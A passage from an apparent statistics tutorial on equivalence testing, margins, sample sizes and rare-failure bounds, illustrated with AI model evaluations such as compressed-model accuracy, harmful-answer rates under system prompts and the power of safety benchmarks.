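Someone who has already seen an interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. Bonás and colleagues compared alterations based on a model's own behaviour with alterations based on a compressed copy's behaviour. Their main analysis established neither a difference nor equivalence. A reviewer then suggested a margin of 7 percentage points, and all five comparisons passed the equivalence test. With the wider intervals the paper uses for its main comparisons, one of the five would have reached −7.01 percentage points and failed.

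Bonás and colleagues disclose all of this, calling the analysis exploratory and saying that nobody had established 7 pp as negligible. Readers can therefore discount the result, which they could not have done if the paper had presented the margin as planned. The threshold in *JudgeSense* is a milder case because the team had seen results from only one of its 25 judges when it set the threshold. Krishnamachari advises researchers to write down the hypothesis and the main measure before running an experiment, and the margin belongs in the same document. A team that chooses a margin after seeing its results can still use it in a test on new data.

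The 7 pp margin has another fault, which would remain even if the researchers had chosen it in advance. In one of the models, Ministral-3-8B, the alterations changed the rate of harmful proposals by only 5.6 to 6.9 pp. If the method based on the compressed copy had done nothing, it would have differed from the other method by about 6 pp, and the two would still have counted as equivalent. In Qwen3.5-9B, where the alterations raised harmful proposals by about 77 pp, the same margin is less than a tenth of the effect, so it is much more informative.

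The data for Ministral-3-8B support a tighter bound than the 7 pp margin. For alterations meant to reduce harmful proposals, the interval for the difference between the two methods runs from −1.4 to +1.7 pp, so the methods probably differ by less than a third of the total effect. Reporting only that the comparison passed at 7 pp would leave this out.

Kim and colleagues also used a wide margin. It was 0.05 for COMETKiwi, an automatic translation metric scored from 0 to 1, although the average scores of the nine systems they compared spanned only 0.056. A system near the top of that range could have counted as equivalent to one near the bottom. The data were again much more precise than the margin required, with an interval extending less than 0.01 to either side of zero.

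### Reporting the tightest margin the data support

Researchers can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one at which their data would pass. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did this in a study of whether language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computation. For the usual 5% error rate, the calculation is

tightest margin = |estimate| + 1.645 × standard error

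The figure 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the procedure tests each direction separately.

Ferrara scored the models' reports by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run receives a higher "something changed" score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored about 0.5007 across 11,216 paired trials, and the smallest margin the data supported was 0.15 percentage points. Ferrara bounded the effect because a very large study can find a statistically significant difference from chance even when the effect is far too small to matter, while a bound shows how large the effect could be.

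With 200 requests per arm, the estimate was −1 pp and the standard error 2.28 pp, so the tightest equivalence margin the data support is about 4.75 pp. If the team cares only about a rise in harmful answers, it needs only the upper bound, which is −1 + 3.75, or about 2.75 pp. Over 10 million requests, that bound still allows up to 275,000 more harmful answers.

Reporting the tightest margin a study supports prevents researchers from choosing a convenient threshold after the fact, and it lets readers with different needs apply their own. But every study has a tightest margin, even a poor one, so readers still have to judge whether the bound is small enough. A bound of 0.15 percentage points is clearly small enough for introspection, because someone using a model's reports would identify the altered run in at most about 15 more of every 10,000 pairs than by guessing, which is too few to help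 with monitoring. The same bound may be too large for harmful answers, because it allows up to 15,000 more of them in every 10 million requests.

The bound of 0.15 pp also covers only the measure from which it was calculated, the models' answers about whether anything had changed. It does not cover the confidence they stated. One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence differed between altered and unaltered runs, with an AUROC of 0.647.

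### How small losses add up

Even a well-chosen margin can fail when evaluators use it repeatedly. Suppose a company accepts each new release of a model if it is at most 2 percentage points less accurate than the last one. Five releases in a row could meet this standard while accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this problem *biocreep*. Each new drug is slightly worse than the one before and then becomes the standard for the next.

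Losing the full 2 pp with every release is the extreme case, since a test with a 5% error rate would rarely pass a release that was truly that much worse. But a large test will usually pass a release that is truly 1 pp worse, and five such releases lose 5 pp in total. Collecting more data makes a pass more likely, because a more precise test is better at confirming that a 1 pp loss is smaller than 2 pp.

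The company can avoid this by comparing every release with a fixed reference, such as the original model. If the first update loses 1.5 pp, the next can lose only 0.5 pp more before the total loss reaches the 2 pp limit. The company could instead allow each of the five releases a loss of 0.4 pp, but a margin one-fifth as wide needs about 25 times as many test items.

To use a fixed reference, the company has to keep the old model available and rerun it alongside each new one, because scores from two years ago are not comparable if the graders or the test have changed. The test items may also have leaked into the training data of newer models, which would make those models look better than they are.

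An old reference can also become too easy to match. If the third release is 6 pp better than the original, the fourth could be nearly 8 pp worse than the third and still pass. A company can prevent this by moving the reference up whenever a release is clearly better, and never moving it down. It should remeasure each new reference on fresh items, since some of the highest-scoring release's lead is probably due to luck.

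## Testing for equivalence and working out the sample size

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no effect, and a study that is too weak will fail to reject that assumption. An equivalence test instead assumes that the effect is at least as large as the margin, so the evaluator needs data that contradict this assumption to show equivalence. Kim and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of proof.

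### Two one-sided tests

The standard method is *TOST*, short for two one-sided tests. Let Δ be the true effect and m the equivalence margin. An effect that matters could be a fall or a rise, so there are two null hypotheses:

Fall: Δ ≤ −m

Rise: Δ ≥ +m

The evaluator tests each one by measuring how far the estimate lies from that edge of the margin, in standard errors:

z(fall) = (estimate + m) ÷ standard error

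z(rise) = (m − estimate) ÷ standard error

A value above 1.645 rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level. The evaluator can claim equivalence only after rejecting both hypotheses, so the p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two p-values. In small samples, a higher cut-off from the t distribution replaces 1.645.

For the new system prompt, the estimate was −1 percentage point (pp) and the standard error was 2.28 pp. With a margin of 5 pp, z(fall) is 4 ÷ 2.28 = 1.75 and z(rise) is 6 ÷ 2.28 = 2.63. The p-values are 0.040 and 0.004, so the team can claim equivalence within 5 pp (p = 0.040, the larger of the two). With a margin of 2 pp, the z values drop to 0.44 and 1.32, and the team can't reject either hypothesis.

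The risk of falsely claiming equivalence stays at or below 5% even though the team runs two tests at that level. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains that two events can't happen together more often than either happens alone. Suppose the new prompt raises the rate of harmful answers by 5 pp or more. To claim equivalence, the team would have to reject the "rise" hypothesis by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. The team would also have to reject the "fall" hypothesis, and this extra requirement can't make a false claim more likely.

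TOST shows equivalence when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. That interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, which leaves 5% in each tail, matching the 5% level of each one-sided test. For the system prompt, it runs from −4.75 to +2.75 pp, which fits inside a margin of ±5 pp but not ±2 pp. Requiring the 95% interval to fit would be a stricter test, with an error rate of 2.5%.

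Whether two models count as equivalent can depend on the choice between a 90% and a 95% interval. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared five-point ratings of sound quality for a small model and GPT-4o mini. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, inside the margin of 0.25, so the two models counted as equivalent. A 95% interval would have run from about −0.02 to 0.25, reaching the edge of the margin.

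### Four possible results

Evaluators can run a significance test and an equivalence test on the same data, and the two results can combine in four ways. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) provides examples of three. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The study compared models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and used an equivalence margin of 0.03. It also trained some designs twice with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training.

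| Result | Comparison | Margin | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different, not equivalent | A simple linear router and the best of the other routers | 0.03 | −0.033 | −0.041 to −0.025 (90%) |
| Equivalent, not different | Two training runs of the "Deep" design | 0.03 | −0.003 | −0.010 to +0.005 (95%) |
| Different and equivalent | Two training runs of the "Wide" design | 0.03 | −0.013 | −0.021 to −0.005 (95%) |
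| Neither | The new and old system prompts | 2 pp | −1 pp | −4.75 to +2.75 pp (90%) |

"Not equivalent" means only that the data do not establish equivalence. The linear router's interval crosses the edge of the margin, so the true gap could still be smaller than 0.03.

The two "Wide" runs count as different and also as equivalent, because the interval excludes zero but stays within the margin. Large tests often give this result because they are precise enough to detect a tiny effect and to show that it falls within the margin.

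The team's test with a margin of 2 percentage points shows neither a difference nor equivalence. The result is inconclusive, and the team would need more requests to settle the question.

### How many items a test needs

An evaluator can work out in advance how many test items are needed for a harmless change to pass. The number is much smaller when both versions of a system answer the same items, because the evaluator can then compare the versions item by item.

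Each item scores +1 if only the new version gets it right, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. *Discordance*, also called churn, is the share of items with a score other than 0. If 65 of 1,000 items go from right to wrong and 55 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 1 percentage point and discordance is 12%.

Squaring the scores gives 1 for each discordant item and 0 for the rest, so the average squared score equals the discordance, D. When the true change is zero, this is also the variance of the scores, and with n items

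standard error = √(D ÷ n)

To pass, the estimate must lie at least 1.645 standard errors inside both edges of the margin. If the true change is zero, chance can push the estimate too far up or too far down. For 80% power, the two risks together must come to 20%, or 10% on each side. A normal distribution has 10% of its values more than 1.28 standard errors above the centre, so the distance from zero to each edge must be 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors. Solving for n gives

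n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × D ÷ m²

With 12% discordance and a margin of 2 pp, this is 8.56 × 0.12 ÷ 0.02², or about 2,570 items.

Singh gets 1,855 items for the same case by using 0.84 in place of 1.28. Singh justifies 1.645 in the appendix but not 0.84. Using 0.84 leaves a 20% risk of failure on each side, so a compressed model exactly as accurate as the original would fail the equivalence test 40% of the time. With 1,855 items, the power to show equivalence is about 60%, not 80%.

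The figure of 0.84 is correct for non-inferiority, where the evaluator wants to rule out only a loss, so a chance error can make the test fail in only one direction. For that claim, 1,855 items give 80% power. Singh's sample sizes for equivalence should all be about 39% larger. With this correction, showing equivalence within 2 pp takes more items than detecting a difference of 2 pp, which is the reverse of a remark in the paper.

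| Goal, at 12% discordance and 80% power | Items needed |
|---|---|
| Show non-inferiority within 2 pp, if the true change is zero | 1,855 |
| Detect a true change of 2 pp | 2,355 |
| Show equivalence within 2 pp, if the true change is zero | 2,570 |
| Show equivalence within 2 pp, if the true change is 1 pp | 7,400 |

The last row assumes that compression lowers the score by 1 pp. The true change is then only 1 pp from the edge of the margin, so the test needs almost three times as many items as it would if the change were zero. Evaluators who expect a small loss should plan for this larger sample. Halving the margin to 1 pp quadruples the number of items, to about 10,300 if the true change is zero.

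Without pairing, the variance depends on accuracy instead of discordance. If two models that are each right about half the time answered separate sets of questions, each would need roughly 10,700 items to show equivalence within 2 pp. Some evaluators collect paired scores but analyze them as unpaired. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight models using 62 per-question scores for each, with a test that treats any two models' scores as unrelated samples. A paired test would probably have given narrower intervals, since models tend to score low on the same questions. Kim and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their translation scores and reached the same conclusions with each.

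The team with the system prompt could also have paired its test by sending the same 200 requests under both prompts. Suppose that 6 requests produced a harmful answer only under the old prompt and 4 only under the new one. Discordance would have been 5%, the standard error would have been 1.58 pp instead of 2.28 pp, and the 90% interval would have run from −3.6 to +1.6 pp. With the same number of graded answers, the team could then have concluded that the prompts were equivalent within a margin of 4 pp.

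With separate requests and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, the 28,000 per arm mentioned earlier are enough only to rule out a rise of that size. Showing equivalence in both directions takes about 39,000 per arm.

### A study of compressed models

Evaluators need an estimate of discordance to use the formula, but few developers publish one. Singh therefore collected public records of how original and compressed models answered individual test items. These records give 1,707 comparisons, each of one pair of models on one task, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Of these, 1,398 involve volunteers' compressed versions of models from 2023, and 309 involve Red Hat's compressed versions of Llama 3.1.

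Median discordance was 12.0%, but the median change in accuracy was only 2.2 percentage points because most of the changes in individual answers cancelled out. The newer Red Hat models had a median discordance of 4.8%, compared with 13.7% for the older ones, but the ratio of discordance to net change was about 5.2 in both groups.

In 145 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, yet in 128 of them it got different items right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. That case comes from the older group and a small test, where an exact tie is more likely, so it shows how changes can cancel out but not how many usually do.

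Singh ran both a significance test and an equivalence test with a 2 pp margin on each of 1,707 comparisons. In 1,207 of them (71%), the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence. They showed equivalence in 121 and a significant difference in 390, and the totals imply that 11 comparisons showed both. The error in the planning formula does not affect these counts because they don't depend on it. But the counts cover only records that people chose to publish, so they can't show how compression behaves in general.

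The records also show that harder tests do not necessarily need more items. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had a median discordance of 4.8%, compared with 14.0% for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which the models scored higher. With the corrected formula, showing equivalence within 2 pp takes about 1,040 items on GPQA and 3,000 on MMLU. Singh drew these figures from different collections of models, so evaluators should still measure discordance on the models they are comparing.

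Singh audited 16 published equivalence claims and found that none had a margin set in advance. The claims came from seven research papers, six model cards or company posts, and three pieces of vendor documentation. Ten used only words such as "negligible". The other six gave a number, but it was the measured result, not a limit. None of the sources released item-by-item results for the tasks behind its claim, so no outsider could run a paired test.

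Singh could not assess the sample size behind five of the claims. Four came with too little information, and the fifth was about image captions, which receive a graded score, whereas Singh's method covers only items marked right or wrong. For the other 11, Singh estimated discordance from similar comparisons in the public records and applied a margin of 2 percentage points. Ten had enough items. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a popular compression method, used 1,838 items, but Singh's formula required 2,010. Singh treated this verdict as uncertain because a slightly lower discordance would reverse it.

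Under the corrected formula, the GPTQ paper needs about 2,780 items. Even at the lower quartile of discordance it needs about 1,890, so the shortfall is less uncertain than Singh thought. The other ten claims still have enough items for a 2 pp margin, and at median discordance they would have enough even for a 1 pp margin. Most of these developers therefore ran large enough tests but left out the information readers need to check their claims.

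Singh had earlier published a harsher finding, that four of the claims had too few items, but withdrew it after ten days. The analysis had used the largest change each source reported as that source's margin, and Singh withdrew it because a measured change is not a limit that anyone had agreed to accept.

#### Comparing two compression methods

Singh also compared GPTQ with AWQ, another method that stores a model's numbers in 4 bits. Both methods use a sample of ordinary text, called calibration data, to decide how to round the numbers. Singh compressed four models with each method, using the same five samples for both. The compressed models answered 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, which gave eight combinations of model and test.

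In five of the eight cases, the more accurate method changed with the calibration sample. For Qwen2.5-7B on the maths problems, GPTQ was 2.2 percentage points ahead with one sample and 2.3 behind with another. Averaged over the five samples, the methods scored 74.3% and 73.7%, but on 17.7% of the problems one was right and the other wrong. At that rate of disagreement, showing equivalence within 2 percentage points would take about 3,780 problems, nearly four times as many as Singh used. Averages over all five samples were much more stable than single comparisons.

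From these results Singh proposes a reporting standard of five lines:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run a paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report discordance beside the net change.
4. Compare the number of items used with the number required.
5. Release the results for each item.

The last line is easy to follow, since the results for a few thousand items take up only a few megabytes, and it lets readers check the rest. The fourth line works only with the corrected sample sizes. The standard also has no line on repeating the compression with other calibration samples, although Singh's experiment shows that relying on a single sample can lead to the wrong winner.

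### What counts as one observation

The formulas assume that the n observations are independent. Krishnamachari describes a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and reports a sample size of a million. The packets share one network layout, one workload and one random seed, so they are a single experimental unit observed many times. Statisticians call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. It makes intervals far too narrow, so an equivalence test can support a claim of no effect when it should not.

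Krishnamachari's remedy is to find the level at which the experiment starts afresh, reduce each independent run to one number, and calculate the interval from those numbers. The tutorial recommends at least ten runs, preferably 30.

The right level depends on the claim. To show that one compressed model is as accurate as the original, an evaluator needs many test items. To show that a compression method preserves accuracy, the evaluator also has to repeat the compression, because each new calibration sample gives a different model. On MMLU in Singh's experiment, the standard deviation across calibration samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the limited number of questions, so adding questions would have done little to settle which method was better.

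The two "Wide" models in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* differed only in their random seed, yet their losses were significantly different. One training run of each design is therefore not enough to show that the designs differ in quality, even when the difference in losses is significant, or that they are equivalent, even when the scores are equal.

For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one observation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe (small programs that read information from a model's internal activations) on ten models, with several training seeds per model. It averaged the difference between the probes over the seeds for each model, then ran TOST on the ten averages. Counting every seed as a separate observation would have made the sample look larger without adding any models.

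Test items can also come in clusters. Suppose the team's 200 requests were really 20 topics, each worded in ten ways. If the model tends to respond similarly to all the wordings of a topic, the extra wordings add little information. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

where k is the number of items in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 200 requests are worth about 54 independent ones. The 90% interval becomes almost twice as wide, and the team can no longer claim equivalence within 5 pp.

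#### Equivalence from three runs

Guo and colleagues tested whether encouraging models to reason at greater length helped them solve permutation puzzles. On the harder puzzles, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points across 12 models, and Guo and colleagues reported the results as consistent with equivalence within 5 points. They ran each condition three times and treated each run as an observation.

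Three runs give a very poor estimate of noise. GPT-4o solved 28.3% of the harder puzzles without encouragement, with a standard deviation of 1.8 pp between runs. For normally distributed results, a standard deviation from three values has a 95% interval from about half to more than six times the estimate, so the true figure could be from 0.9 to 11 pp. The t distribution allows for this uncertainty, but the verdict then depends on how the runs are analysed. Treating GPT-4o's six runs as two separate samples gives a 90% interval for the gain of −2.2 to +3.9 pp. Pairing the runs by seed widens it to −3.4 to just under +5.0 pp if the standard error stays the same, which barely passes.

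Guo and colleagues had much better data, because each model attempted 5,000 puzzles in each condition. Suppose that 3,000 of the puzzles are hard and that, for 20% of those, encouragement changes whether the model solves the puzzle. Comparing the conditions puzzle by puzzle would then give a 90% interval of about ±1.3 pp around the estimate. This interval would still apply only to that model and puzzles of that kind.

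### Power before and after the data

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate *observed power*, the power their study had to detect an effect of the size they observed. This adds no information because the p-value determines observed power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value gives lower observed power.

The team's p-value of 0.66 corresponds to an observed power of 7%. A test with 200,000 requests per arm and the same p-value would also have an observed power of 7%, even though its estimate would be within 0.03 pp of zero and its 95% interval would extend only 0.14 pp to either side. Observed power therefore can't distinguish the team's test, which provides almost no information about small effects, from one that nearly rules them out.

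The minimum detectable effect does distinguish them, because it depends on the standard error and not on the estimate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reported both figures for one null result. Spiro tested whether forecasters on Metaculus had started to follow language models after the launch of ChatGPT. Across 179 questions that were open before and after the launch, Spiro measured how far the community's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, after allowing for movement towards the true outcome. The estimate was 0.023, or about 2.3% of the way, with a standard error of 0.025 and a p-value of 0.36.

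Spiro reports 23% power to detect an effect of the observed size. That figure depends only on the estimate divided by its standard error, as the p-value does, so it adds no information. The minimum detectable effect of 0.063 is more useful because it shows that the study would probably have missed a movement of less than about 6% of the way. The 95% interval, from −0.027 to 0.073, includes both no movement and a movement of 7% of the way.

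Spiro also estimates that about 500 questions would give adequate power to detect an effect of 0.023. The reported minimum detectable effect implies that roughly 1,300 would be needed, because detecting an effect 2.7 times smaller takes about 7.5 times as many questions.

#### Null results that theory predicts

Researchers who expect a null result especially need to check what their experiment could have detected. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders different pieces of information about a yes-or-no question. The traders then bought and sold a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. If they learned from one another's trades, the final price should have been close to the correct value.

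The experiment's first wave, in January 2026, used 1,772 such markets and 12 teams built from eight models. Galanis varied the difficulty of the puzzle, the starting price, the number of trading rounds, whether traders could post public comments, and whether their instructions told them to plan ahead. Economic theory predicts that none of these factors matters if the traders are fully rational, so an experiment too weak to detect their effects would have seemed to confirm the theory.

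Galanis measured accuracy by the log error, which is minus the natural logarithm of the final price of the correct answer. It is 0 for a perfect price, 0.69 for a price of 0.5, and more than 30 when a market settles firmly on the wrong answer. Such failures were uncommon, but they raised the mean log error to 5.2, while the median was 0.09. Galanis then simulated the experiment to find the smallest effects its analysis could detect.

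The null result for the instruction to plan ahead is more informative for some puzzles than for others. In the hardest puzzle, the median log error was 0.69, and the experiment could detect a change of 0.36. It would probably have detected an increase in the typical price of the correct answer from 0.50 to about 0.72. Galanis rightly calls this null result informative, but only about large improvements. In the second-hardest puzzle, the median log error was 0.28 and the smallest detectable change was 0.38. The experiment could have missed the effect of even an instruction that removed the error completely, so that null result doesn't show whether planning ahead helps.

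The smallest detectable change in the average log error was 0.83 for public comments and about 2.0 for the number of rounds. Galanis considers both null results informative because these changes are only 7% and 17% of the standard deviation. But the few failed markets make the standard deviation very large, and a change of 2.0 is almost 40% of the average error.

Running six rounds instead of three lowered the log error by an estimated 1.8, with a 95% interval from roughly −4 to +1. These data are compatible with a large benefit from the extra rounds, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that the number of rounds has no effect. To claim that the number of rounds makes no meaningful difference, Galanis would have needed an equivalence margin and an interval that fitted inside it.

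Markets with the same team of traders tend to give similar results, so Galanis used standard errors clustered by team, of which there were 12. Clustered standard errors are usually larger than ordinary ones, and with ordinary ones the effect of six rounds becomes statistically significant. Galanis acknowledges that a cautious standard error can favour a theory that predicts no effect. In an equivalence test, though, it makes a claim of no effect harder to support, because a wider interval is harder to fit inside the margin.

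### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods give the probability that an effect is negligible, which neither a p-value nor a confidence interval does. They need a *prior*, a statement of how likely different effect sizes were before the data came in. Combining the prior with the data gives the *posterior*, the updated probabilities.

One Bayesian method uses a *region of practical equivalence*, which plays the same role as the equivalence margin. The evaluator calculates the posterior probability that the effect lies inside the region and can claim equivalence if that probability is high enough, for instance above 95%.

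If a movement of less than 5% of the way towards the models' forecasts is too small to matter in Spiro's study, the region runs from −0.05 to +0.05. With a prior that treats all effect sizes as equally likely, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on 0.023 with a standard deviation of 0.025. About 86% of it lies inside the region, which leaves a 14% chance of an effect that matters. TOST gives a p-value of 0.14 for the same margin, so the two methods nearly agree under this prior.

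A *Bayes factor* answers a different question, namely how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. To compare an effect of exactly zero with some effect, the evaluator has to say how large the effect would probably be if there were one. A common choice is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. With s for the standard error and z for the estimate divided by s, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

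√(1 + τ²/s²) × exp[ −(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²) ]

For Spiro's estimate, z is 0.92. If τ is 0.05, most plausible effects move people less than 10% of the way towards the models, and the Bayes factor is 1.6, which barely favours no effect. If τ is 0.25, a movement of half the way is also plausible, and the Bayes factor rises to 6.6, which many researchers would call moderate evidence for no effect.

Both calculations use the same data. The wider prior puts much of its weight on large effects, which the data contradict, so the alternative hypothesis predicts the data badly and the null hypothesis looks better by comparison. A researcher can therefore strengthen a claim of no effect by assuming that any effect would have been large.

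The result from a region of practical equivalence also depends on the prior, but in the opposite direction. The posterior probability that the effect is negligible is 92% with τ at 0.05 and 86% with τ at 0.25. A researcher who was already confident that any effect was tiny, and so set τ at 0.02, would get a probability above 99% and could claim equivalence from data that fail TOST.

A Bayes factor can help separate evidence for no effect from a lack of evidence, since a value near 1 means the data hardly favour either hypothesis. But this form of Bayes factor tests for an effect of exactly zero, so the region of practical equivalence is usually closer to what an evaluator needs to know. With either method, evaluators should record the prior and the margin before seeing the data, and report how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

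## When the outcome is rare

Serious failures of an AI system are often so rare that none appear in a test. Suppose the team with the new system prompt sends the model 520 requests for help with serious crimes, and graders find no harmful answers. The usual standard error, √[p(1 − p)/n], is then zero, which wrongly implies that the team knows the rate exactly. The team needs another way to work out which rates are consistent with finding no harmful answers.

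### What a clean result rules out

If each prompt independently draws a harmful answer with probability p, the chance that n prompts draw none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 520 prompts, it gives an upper limit of about 0.58%, or roughly one harmful answer in 174. If the chatbot received 10 million such requests a year, finding no harmful answers in the test would still be consistent with up to 58,000 a year in use.

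A similar rule for a few failures replaces the 3 with 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. A single harmful answer among the 520 would therefore raise the bound to about 0.9%.

Drug regulators have long relied on this arithmetic. ICH, an international body that sets common standards for regulators, has a guideline on how many patients should take a drug before approval, which accepts 100 patients followed for a year. If none has a serious side effect, ICH considers this reasonable assurance that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. The 3% is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that regulators use the same arithmetic to label how common a side effect is, which can make effects that nobody saw in the trials look more frequent than they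 are.

### How strongly a clean result argues for safety

An evaluator may also want to know how far a clean result should change people's minds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two stated rates. For a clean result it is

Λ = [(1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds. If Λ is 1, the result favors neither rate, and if Λ is near 0, the result is strong evidence for the lower rate.

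A clean result on 520 prompts does little to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because a system has a 59% chance of a clean result at the higher rate and a 77% chance at the lower. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 44% instead of 50%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the chances of a clean result are 0.5% and 7.4%, and the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to 7%. But a clean result would be surprising at either of those rates, so the true rate is probably lower than both.

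How small the ratio should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. This regulator needs a ratio of 0.01. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from half that rate then requires 915 clean prompts. The same test requires about 9,200 at a harm rate of 0.1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

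Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given budget. For a fixed set of prompts, no result argues more strongly for safety than a clean one, so the number of prompts sets the ceiling. The lowest harm rate that a clean result can tell from a fraction r of itself is about

p(min) = ln(1/τ) ÷ [N × (1 − r)]

where N is the largest feasible number of prompts and τ is the required ratio. With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and a ratio of only 0.5, this is 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. At rarer harm rates, even a clean result on all 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur concludes that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

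The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about cost, and companies with automated graders can exceed it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases. Using ten times as many prompts lowers the boundary by a factor of ten but doesn't remove it.

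#### A clean result against one failure

Kaur also asks which would carry more weight, a clean result or a single harmful answer among the n prompts. For one failure the ratio is

Λ₁ = (1 ÷ r) × [(1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ⁻¹

With r = 0.5, the failure itself doubles the odds of the higher rate, and the 519 clean answers lower them. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a result with one failure raises the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.54 overall, whereas a clean result would have lowered them by a factor of 1.3. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Above that, the clean result is stronger evidence. At a rate of 1%, for example, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so getting none would be surprising.

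A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the system only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Above that range, a single failure also favours the *lower* rate, because we would expect more than one failure at the higher rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, for example, both results favour the lower rate, and the clean result favours it more strongly. The comparison also concerns only how often a model fails. If the question is whether the model can produce a particular dangerous output at all, one reproduced example is enough to show that it can, and no number of clean answers can show that it can't.

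### Bounding a rate and detecting a change

Showing that an intervention had no effect requires comparing two systems, which takes far more data than bounding the harm rate of one. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to put one system's harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an intervention halved a 1% rate, a team needs 3,679 prompts in each arm with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one.

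Kaur worked out the power of eight existing test suites to detect the same halving. The lowest and highest figures, and those for two widely used sets of harmful requests, were:

| Suite | Prompts | What it measures | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful answers | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful answers | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | Multiple-choice questions about safety | 59.3% |

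The calculation uses only the number of prompts and an assumed harm rate, so it does not rank the suites by quality. The suites at the two extremes do not count harmful answers. Power is around 20% for the two that do. If an intervention doubled the rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 1%, a team using AdvBench would miss the change about three times in four.

Kaur assumes that each arm gets its own prompts. Sending the same prompts to both versions helps most if the intervention fixes half of the failing prompts and breaks no others. In that case about 1,350 prompts would be enough. If the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, sharing prompts barely reduces the number needed.

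Showing that the rate did not change takes even more prompts. With a true rate of 1% in both arms and an equivalence margin of 0.5 percentage points, the formula for separate prompts gives about 6,800 prompts per arm. With a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.05 points, it gives about 68,000. Studies of patients have the same problem, as in the Kenyan trial, where the rate of treatment failure was 2%.

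An evaluator could avoid these numbers by keeping a margin of 1 percentage point, but the result would mean little. If two systems each produce no failures on 520 prompts, both failure rates are put below 0.58%. Any difference between them then fits inside the margin, even if one system fails once in 200 requests and the other once in 200,000.

Ratios describe rare events better than differences in percentage points, but when only one arm has events, the estimated ratio is zero or infinite. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* explains that this leads some researchers to say that their sample was too small to conclude anything. Such a sample can still be evidence of a difference. If 8 of 520 prompts fail under the old system prompt and none under the new one, the probability that all eight failures would fall in the same arm by chance is less than 1%. The data are uninformative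 about the ratio only when neither arm has any failures.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) describe such a case in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. A sample of 2,000 answers from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contains no insecure comparison, so samples of that size usually can't show whether fine-tuning changed the failure rate. The team needed a few hundred thousand answers in total to show that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer.

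### Getting more from each test

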